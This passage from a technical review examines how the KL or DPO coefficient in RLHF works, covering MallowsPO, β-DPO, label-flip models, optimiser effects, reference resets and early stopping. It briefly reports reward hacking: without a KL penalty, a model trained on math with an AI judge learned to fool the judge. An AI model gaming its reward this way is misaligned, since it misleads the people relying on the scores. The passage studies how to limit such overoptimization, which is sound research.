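Even subtracting the average can do harm when the reward for one answer depends on the others. A developer who wants the policy to be as divided as people are might reward each answer for its popularity and penalise it for matching other answers in the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that GRPO doesn't reach the target distribution with such a reward. For a 70 to 30 target, their formula predicts that the policy will give the majority answer 97% of the time with groups of eight and 100% with groups of four. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on survey questions, with two samples per question and no KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. GRPO raised the squared error against human opinion from 0.20 to 0.49, while a version that credits each answer with its effect on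 the whole group cut it to 0.08.

### A coefficient for each prompt

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, vary DPO's coefficient according to how much people are likely to disagree about a prompt. They use Mallows' model of rankings, in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it is from a central one. A dispersion index φ between 0 and 1 controls how fast the probability falls. In the version closest to DPO, the predicted probability that answer 1 wins is

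sigmoid(c × λ₀ × Δ), with c = −2 log φ,

where λ₀ is the ordinary coefficient and Δ is the change in the policy's log-odds. The prompt's own coefficient is λ = cλ₀. It is large when people agree and close to zero when every answer is equally likely to win.

In this model, an answer's utility is minus its place in the central ranking, so c is the raters' rationality coefficient on that prompt and λ₀ is κ. MallowsPO therefore keeps κ constant and sets λ = κb. It would use λ = 1.5 for the code and 0.25 for the essay. This is the opposite of matching, under which the policy moves less where raters are noisier. MallowsPO estimates the quality gap behind the noisy votes and moves the policy by that amount.

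Chen and colleagues estimate dispersion from how uncertain the language model is about each next token in the two answers, not from measured rater disagreement. They then rescale the estimates so that c averages 1. Questions such as which city the Summer Palace is in get a high c, and requests for advice on becoming a famous writer get a low one. That looks sensible, but a model can also be uncertain because the same good answer can be worded in many ways. For film reviews, nearly all the estimates lie between 0.8 and 1.2. With λ₀ = 0.1, the fitted change in the policy's log-odds on a 70 to 30 pair would be 10.6 at c = 0.8 and 7.1 at c = 1.2. The estimates vary more for Anthropic's conversations.

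On those conversations, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with MallowsPO beat one trained with DPO 57.7% of the time at λ₀ = 0.1 and 50.7% at 0.5, with GPT-4 as judge. On Llama-3-8B, MallowsPO's length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model was higher than DPO's in five of six settings, but at the best setting the gain was only from 42.6% to 43.1%. Raters' disagreement can't explain the Llama result, because each training pair consisted of the best and worst of five answers as scored by a reward model. Chen and colleagues say they have yet to explain why the method works.

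*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also reports mixed results from adding several modifications to DPO one at a time. Scaling by dispersion alone changed the average of four win rates by 0.16 points. Adding it last, after three other changes, raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.5% to 51.7% with GPT-4 as judge, but only from 63.4% to 63.9% with Llama-3-70B as judge.

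### A coefficient for each pair or batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, adjust the coefficient by how clearly the policy already separates the two answers. For each pair, M is λ₀ times the change in the policy's log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. The pair's coefficient is

λ = λ₀ × [1 + α(M − M₀)],

where M₀ is a running average of M and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. With λ₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a pair 1 above the average gets 0.15 and a pair 1 below it gets 0.05. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so M is zero and every pair gets the same coefficient.

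The motivation came from comparing two versions of Anthropic's data. The "low gap" version kept the original pairs, while the "high gap" version replaced each rejected answer with one from a small fine-tuned model, which made the chosen answer easier to recognise. Raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a Pythia model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the low-gap data but improved it on the high-gap data.

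Adjusting the coefficient separately for each pair was unstable. When 40% of the data came from the high-gap version, ordinary DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, separate coefficients won 16.8%, and one adjusted coefficient for each batch won 34.9%. Wu and colleagues therefore adjust the coefficient once per batch, and also leave out a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs with unusual values of M. On the original data, the two changes together raised the win rate of the largest Pythia model from 51.5% to 57.1%. The adjusted coefficient alone gave 55.2%, and the filtering alone gave 53.4%.

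A batch average gives little information about individual subjects. If M has a standard deviation of 1 and a batch contains 64 unrelated pairs, the batch average has a standard deviation of 0.125. With the settings above, the coefficient would usually stay between 0.09 and 0.11. Code and essays would get noticeably different coefficients only if the developer put them in separate batches.

MallowsPO and β-DPO seem to give opposite advice about noise. MallowsPO lowers the coefficient when people disagree, while Wu and colleagues raise it on high-gap pairs to avoid overfitting to noise. But they mean different things by noise, and on close calls both methods lower the coefficient. Comparing MallowsPO with the version of β-DPO that adjusts each pair separately shows where they diverge:

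| Pair | MallowsPO | β-DPO, per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended prompt, two similar answers | Lower | Lower |
| Open-ended prompt, one answer plainly bad | Lower | Higher |
| Factual prompt, correct label | Higher | Higher |
| Factual prompt, label flipped by mistake | Higher | Lower |

The last row assumes that the policy has already learned enough to disagree with the label. MallowsPO uses the uncertainty of the model's predictions but not which answer won, so it can't detect that the label is wrong.

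### Temperatures in the reward model

*Labels have Human Values* puts the adjustment in the reward model. Each group of values has a learned temperature t, and the predicted probability of a vote is sigmoid((r₁ − r₂)/t). If a comparison belongs to several groups, the model averages their temperatures. On Anthropic's comparisons, accuracy was 64%, up from 61% for the model that ignored the groups. The average calibration slope moved from 1.13 to 1.00, and its standard deviation across groups fell from 0.15 to 0.06. The method also gives each group its own reward, so the temperatures may not account for all of the improvement.

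*Labels have Human Values* doesn't train a policy, and a developer who did would have to choose whether to divide the rewards by t. Dividing the reward gap by t gives log-odds, so a KL coefficient of 1 would match the raters in every group. Leaving the rewards undivided treats them as utilities, and the KL coefficient then acts as a constant κ.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability ε that each label is the reverse of what the rater intended. The observed label has probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where p is its probability without flips. A second model predicts ε from the answers' lengths, their likelihood under the policy, and the policy's reward gap. With 40% of labels flipped on the UltraFeedback data set, a Pythia model trained this way ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for one trained with DPO. Their win rates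 were closer, at 69.8% and 64.4%.

This test was favourable because the experimenters flipped labels wherever a formula based on features of the answers exceeded a threshold, and the model that predicted the flips used answer length as its input. Human mistakes are unlikely to be so predictable. Without added flips, accuracy still rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate was no better than DPO's.

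### Why a lower b can make the policy more cautious or bolder

The literature describes small coefficients in two seemingly conflicting ways, each correct for a different stage of training. Chen and colleagues describe a low c as giving a comparison less weight, while Wu and colleagues associate a low coefficient with aggressive updates.

Take a reward model that assumes a rationality coefficient b and predicts sigmoid(bg) for a score gap g. If raters prefer answer 1 with probability p, gradient descent on the loss changes the gap at a rate of

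b × (p − sigmoid(bg)).

For a single vote, p is 1 and g starts at zero, so the rate begins at b/2, and halving b halves the first step. For a split vote, training stops when sigmoid(bg) equals p, at g = logit(p)/b, where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). Halving b therefore doubles the final gap. For a 70 to 30 pair, the gap is 0.85 at b = 1 and 1.69 at b = 0.5. The gap grows because a lower b means noisier raters, and with noisier raters it takes a larger difference in quality to produce the same split.

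Solving the equation for the 70 to 30 pair shows when the order reverses. Training time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate:

| Training time | Gap at b = 1 | Gap at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 1.51 |
| No limit | 0.85 | 1.69 |

If a developer stops training the reward model at time 4 and then trains an evenly split policy with a KL coefficient of 1, the lower b keeps the policy closer to where it started. The policy gives answer 1 in 59% of cases instead of 62%. If the reward model trains to convergence, the lower b moves the policy further from its start, to 84% instead of 70%.

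In DPO, the coefficient λ takes the place of b. In the gradient Xu and colleagues give, each label moves the policy's log-odds in proportion to λ times one minus the predicted probability of that label, which is λ/2 at the start of training. A smaller λ therefore makes the early updates smaller but the final change in the log-odds larger, at 0.85/λ for the 70 to 30 pair.

It also matters whether the lower b applies to some of the votes on a pair or to all of them. Horter and colleagues could suppress biased votes because other votes on the same question kept a high b and outweighed them. If every vote on essays gets the same low b, there is nothing to outweigh them, and the fitted gaps for essays grow. A developer who only wants essays to count for less should multiply their part of the loss by a weight instead. This slows learning without changing the gap at which it stops:

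| Adjustment | Initial push from one vote | Final gap, 70 to 30 pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.69 |
| Loss multiplied by 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Flip probability ε = 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.61 |

Assuming that some labels are flipped has the same two effects as a lower b, because the fit treats some dissenting votes as mistakes.

The optimiser can hide the early slowdown caused by a lower b. Chen and colleagues trained their Pythia models with RMSprop, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. If b is halved for every prompt, the gradients shrink but RMSprop largely compensates. The first steps are then about as large as before, and the model moves further from the reference model than it would with the original b almost from the start. If b is lower only for essays, RMSprop can't restore the balance between subjects, and the model still learns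 more slowly from essays at first.

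## Whether the coefficient controls the trained model

Under all three views of the KL coefficient, the choice of λ assumes that training reaches the optimal policy. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps. If the resulting model depends mainly on the learning rate or the optimiser, choosing λ carefully makes little difference.

### Coefficients in published recipes

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports human ratings of InstructGPT models trained with different KL coefficients. Ratings were poor at 0 and at 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. The team did not rescale its rewards, so if the reward model was well calibrated, these coefficients are values of λ, and the best-rated ones are 50 to 100 times smaller than matching requires.

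Other recipes also use small coefficients. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, applied the penalty to whitened rewards. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) normalised rewards by their running mean. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) did not normalise rewards, but its comparisons came from language models instead of people. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in early RLHF. The more recent *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

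| Recipe | KL coefficient | Scale of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, best values | 0.01 to 0.02 | Kept |
| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO | 0.1, or 0.5 for summaries | No separate reward; the loss adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer |
| *Llama 2*, 7B and 13B models | 0.01 | Divided by the standard deviation |
| *Llama 2*, 34B and 70B models | 0.005 | Divided by the standard deviation |
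| *Qwen Technical Report* | 0.04 | Normalised by the running mean |
| *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* | 0.05 | Kept |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models | No rescaling in the stated formula |
| *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, best value for a 1.5B model | 0.1 | Kept; labels from GPT-4.1 Nano |

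Rescaling can't explain why these numbers are so far below 1. Llama 2's coefficient of 0.01 on whitened rewards would be equivalent to λ = 1 only if the log-odds reward had a standard deviation of 100.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes whitening with and without a shift in the mean, but only the change of scale affects λ. Developers change λ if they whiten the reward before subtracting the penalty, but not if they whiten the difference, because that scales the reward and the penalty by the same factor.

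Averaging log-probabilities over tokens has a much larger effect. If a DPO loss uses the average instead of the sum, a coefficient of 2 on 200-token answers acts like a coefficient of 0.01 on the sum. A coefficient above 1 with averaging is therefore not evidence of matching.

The reasons developers give for their coefficients have little to do with rater noise. *Llama 2* cites stable training and less reward hacking. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that a smaller coefficient helped with 70-billion-parameter reward models but not with smaller ones. This is consistent with the view that the coefficient should follow reward-model error. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) chose 0.02 and 0.03 after a brief search because the score from a separate "gold" reward model was improving.

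Some recent recipes have no KL coefficient. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, were trained without a KL penalty, while Kimi K2 was trained with one. As of 2026, Lambert still describes the penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF.

At λ = 0.02, the optimal policy would turn a 51 to 49 split among raters into 88 to 12, starting from even odds. If raters split 70 to 30 on a pair, its log-odds would move by 42. Whether training gets anywhere near that policy depends on the optimiser.

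### When a smaller coefficient moves the policy less

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference comparisons. The optimiser was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps are proportional to the gradient, with the same learning rate throughout. Averaged over five random seeds, the final KL divergence per token was 0.04 with the coefficient λ at 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. The smallest coefficient moved the policy least, although in theory it should have moved it furthest.

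Kruzhilov explains this by asking when training effectively stops:

1. For a pair with a single vote, the loss is −log sigmoid(λΔ), where Δ is the change in the policy's log-odds in favour of the chosen answer. The size of its slope is λ/(1 + e^(λΔ)).
2. Suppose progress stops once the slope falls to a tolerance τ. This tolerance stands for noise in the gradients, the shrinking learning rate and the limited number of steps.
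3. Setting the slope equal to τ gives Δ = ln(λ/τ − 1)/λ.
4. The slope is steepest at the start, when Δ = 0 and the slope is λ/2. If λ is 2τ or less, training never gets going. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone.
5. To find the peak, let v = λ/τ − 1, so that Δ = ln v/(τ(1 + v)). The derivative is zero when ln v = 1 + 1/v, which gives v ≈ 3.59 and λ ≈ 4.6τ.

In a finer sweep, the KL divergence peaked between λ = 0.0025 and 0.003, so the tolerance τ was about 0.0006 and the dead zone ended at about 0.0012. Fitting the whole curve gave nearly the same τ, but this only checks consistency because both estimates use the same runs. The formula also overstates how far the policy moves, since the average change in log-odds on held-out pairs was about a third of the predicted change.

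Rater noise would make the dead zone wider. If a share p of raters prefers answer 1, the initial slope is λ(p − 1/2), so training on that pair starts only when λ exceeds τ/(p − 1/2). With τ = 0.0006, the threshold is 0.0012 for a unanimous pair, 0.003 for a 70 to 30 pair and 0.012 for a 55 to 45 pair. A very small coefficient should exaggerate narrow majorities enormously, yet under plain SGD it may hardly move the policy on them at all. (Pairs share the model's parameters, so training on one pair can still change the policy's odds on another.)

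The sweep also allows a direct test of whether training reached the optimum. At the optimum, λΔ equals the raters' log-odds, so it should be the same at every coefficient. The medians on held-out pairs were:

| λ | KL per token | Median Δ | λΔ | Predicted share of votes for the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.005 | 50% |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 70 | 0.14 | 53% |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 49 | 0.49 | 62% |
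| 0.04 | 0.13 | 24 | 0.96 | 72% |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 3.6 | 97% |

The raters were the same throughout, so these predictions can't all be right. Between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.01, the coefficient has a weak effect in the expected direction. Reducing it by a factor of 30 increases the median change in log-odds by a factor of 4.

### What adaptive optimisers hide

Most developers train with Adam or its variant AdamW. Like RMSprop, these optimisers largely cancel the effect of λ on step size, unless the gradients become so small that a constant in the formula, usually 10⁻⁸, dominates. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training, this constant halves the step size at λ = 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B and at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2. The usual DPO coefficients of 0.01 to 0.2 are at least about a thousand times larger, so developers who use them with AdamW are unlikely to see this slowdown.

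AdamW makes the early steps about equally large whatever λ is, so a run with a small λ may still end long before Δ reaches its optimal value for that λ.

Kruzhilov proposes removing λ from the step size by changing the loss to

(1/λ) × log[(1 + e^(−λΔ))/2].

This is the DPO loss minus ln 2, divided by λ. It has the same minimum, but its slope starts at 1/2 for every λ, so there is no dead zone. Under the same stopping rule, a smaller coefficient always moves the policy further. With plain SGD, this is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by λ, so it makes tuning easier but isn't a better objective. Kruzhilov found no significant difference in benchmark scores between the two losses over eight paired runs at λ = 0.01, with learning rates adjusted to match.

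The new loss does make it easier to see how far a run has moved. The standard loss can hide this because it depends only on λΔ. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov trained one model at λ = 0.01 and another at λ = 0.02 with half the learning rate. Their validation losses stayed within about 0.005 of each other from the first epoch, but the KL divergence per token ended at 0.81 for the first model and 0.28 for the second. The second model also had a higher length-controlled win rate, at 62% against 49%.

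### Resetting the reference model

Reinforcement learning with a reward model gives another test of whether λ determines the result. If each round of training reaches its optimum and the resulting policy becomes the reference model for the next round, k rounds at λ should give the same policy as one run at λ/k, as with repeated picking by raters.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the true reward. After about five rounds, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with a coefficient of 0.3 and resets should match one trained with a coefficient of 0.06 and no resets. The two models reached similar learned rewards, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Two models at the same optimum would have the same true reward, so at least one of these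 did not reach it.

The final win rates against reference summaries, with the true reward model as judge, were:

| Model | KL penalty, no resets | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed coefficient in the sweep matched the results with resets. The researchers attribute the gain from resets to the later part of each round. After the learned reward had levelled off, the gradients kept shrinking and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own answers. Longer rounds generally helped, which fits this explanation.

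The advantage was less consistent on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Resets raised the win rate from 16.9% to 17.4% for the smallest model but lowered it from 27.6% to 27.1% and from 52.8% to 49.2% for the two larger ones. Resets therefore don't reliably improve the trained model, but the summarisation result still shows that λ alone doesn't determine the model's quality.

### Early stopping and explicit penalties

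A developer can also limit how far the policy moves by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little more than early stopping in their overoptimization experiments. At a given distance from the initial model, the penalty raised the learned reward without raising the true one, so they set the coefficient to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments. Even with the coefficient at zero, PPO slowed the policy's movement away from the initial model by limiting how much the policy changed at each update.

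*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a higher learned reward at the same distance means the penalty produces a different policy, even if that policy is no better by the true reward. Lambert makes the stronger claim that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance, though training may need more steps to reach that distance. Gao and colleagues' results contradict this claim, at least in their setup.

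The AlpacaFarm experiments favour having a penalty. The researchers stopped every run early according to its win rate, and still got better results with a KL penalty than without any regularisation:

| Qwen 2.5 model | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

They tried several coefficients for each model and reported the best, which gave the penalty more chances to do well. But differences this large are hard to explain by selection alone, and early stopping benefited from a win rate measured during training.

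Whether a penalty helps also depends on the reward. On grade-school mathematics problems, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared rewards from a program that checked the answers with rewards from a small language model that judged them. With the program, a coefficient of 0.05 lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy from 52% to 44% and barely changed the 1.5B model's. With the judge, the same coefficient raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 2% to 56%, because without a penalty the model learned to fool the judge. These results are consistent with using a larger coefficient when the reward is less accurate.

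*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as another way to limit how far the policy may move. For a suitable coefficient λ, maximising reward minus the penalty gives the same policy as maximising reward within a fixed KL budget. The paper adds that a smaller budget doesn't correct a wrong reward, since training still maximises that reward within the budget.

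### Measuring KL and the policy's odds

The same λ can produce different policies, so developers should also measure the KL divergence that the policy reaches, which they can estimate from a sample of its answers. According to Lambert, researchers track this number closely during training, partly because a very large value can reveal a bug. Anyone reporting it needs to say whether it is per token or per answer, since a divergence of 0.83 per token adds up to 249 over a 300-token answer.

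A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the reward is still accurate, because the direction in which the policy moves matters as well as the distance. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared the KL penalty with a method that keeps the policy where the reward model has training data. With the KL penalty, the gold reward rose consistently only while the policy had moved a small distance, while the other method avoided overoptimization at larger distances.

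The KL divergence also doesn't show whether the policy reflects the raters' odds. In Kruzhilov's run at λ = 0.3, it was 0.01 per token, yet the median change in log-odds on held-out pairs was 12, which multiplies the odds by about 160,000. One reason is that small differences per token add up, so 0.04 per token comes to 12 over 300 tokens. Another is that the divergence is averaged over the policy's own answers, which may be unlike those in the held-out pairs.

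Developers can compare the policy with the raters directly by fitting

P(raters prefer answer 1) = sigmoid(aΔ)

to held-out votes. The fitted a is the coefficient the policy behaves as if it had been trained with, and matching requires a = 1. If raters split 70 to 30 on a typical HelpSteer3 pair, the medians in Kruzhilov's sweep suggest an a of about 0.07 for the run at λ = 0.3 and 0.012 for the run at λ = 0.002. The coefficients the developer set differ by a factor of 150, but the effective ones differ by only 6.

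Raters should vote on answers the policy might give. Changes in log-odds that reflect only wording will lower the fitted a, so a value below 1 can mean either that the policy exaggerates the raters' preferences or that it has changed in ways unrelated to them. Plotting the raters' vote shares against Δ can help distinguish these two cases. If vote shares rise steadily with Δ but too slowly, the policy is exaggerating real preferences. If they hardly change with Δ, the policy's changes are mostly unrelated to the raters' preferences, and raising λ would make those changes smaller but no more accurate.
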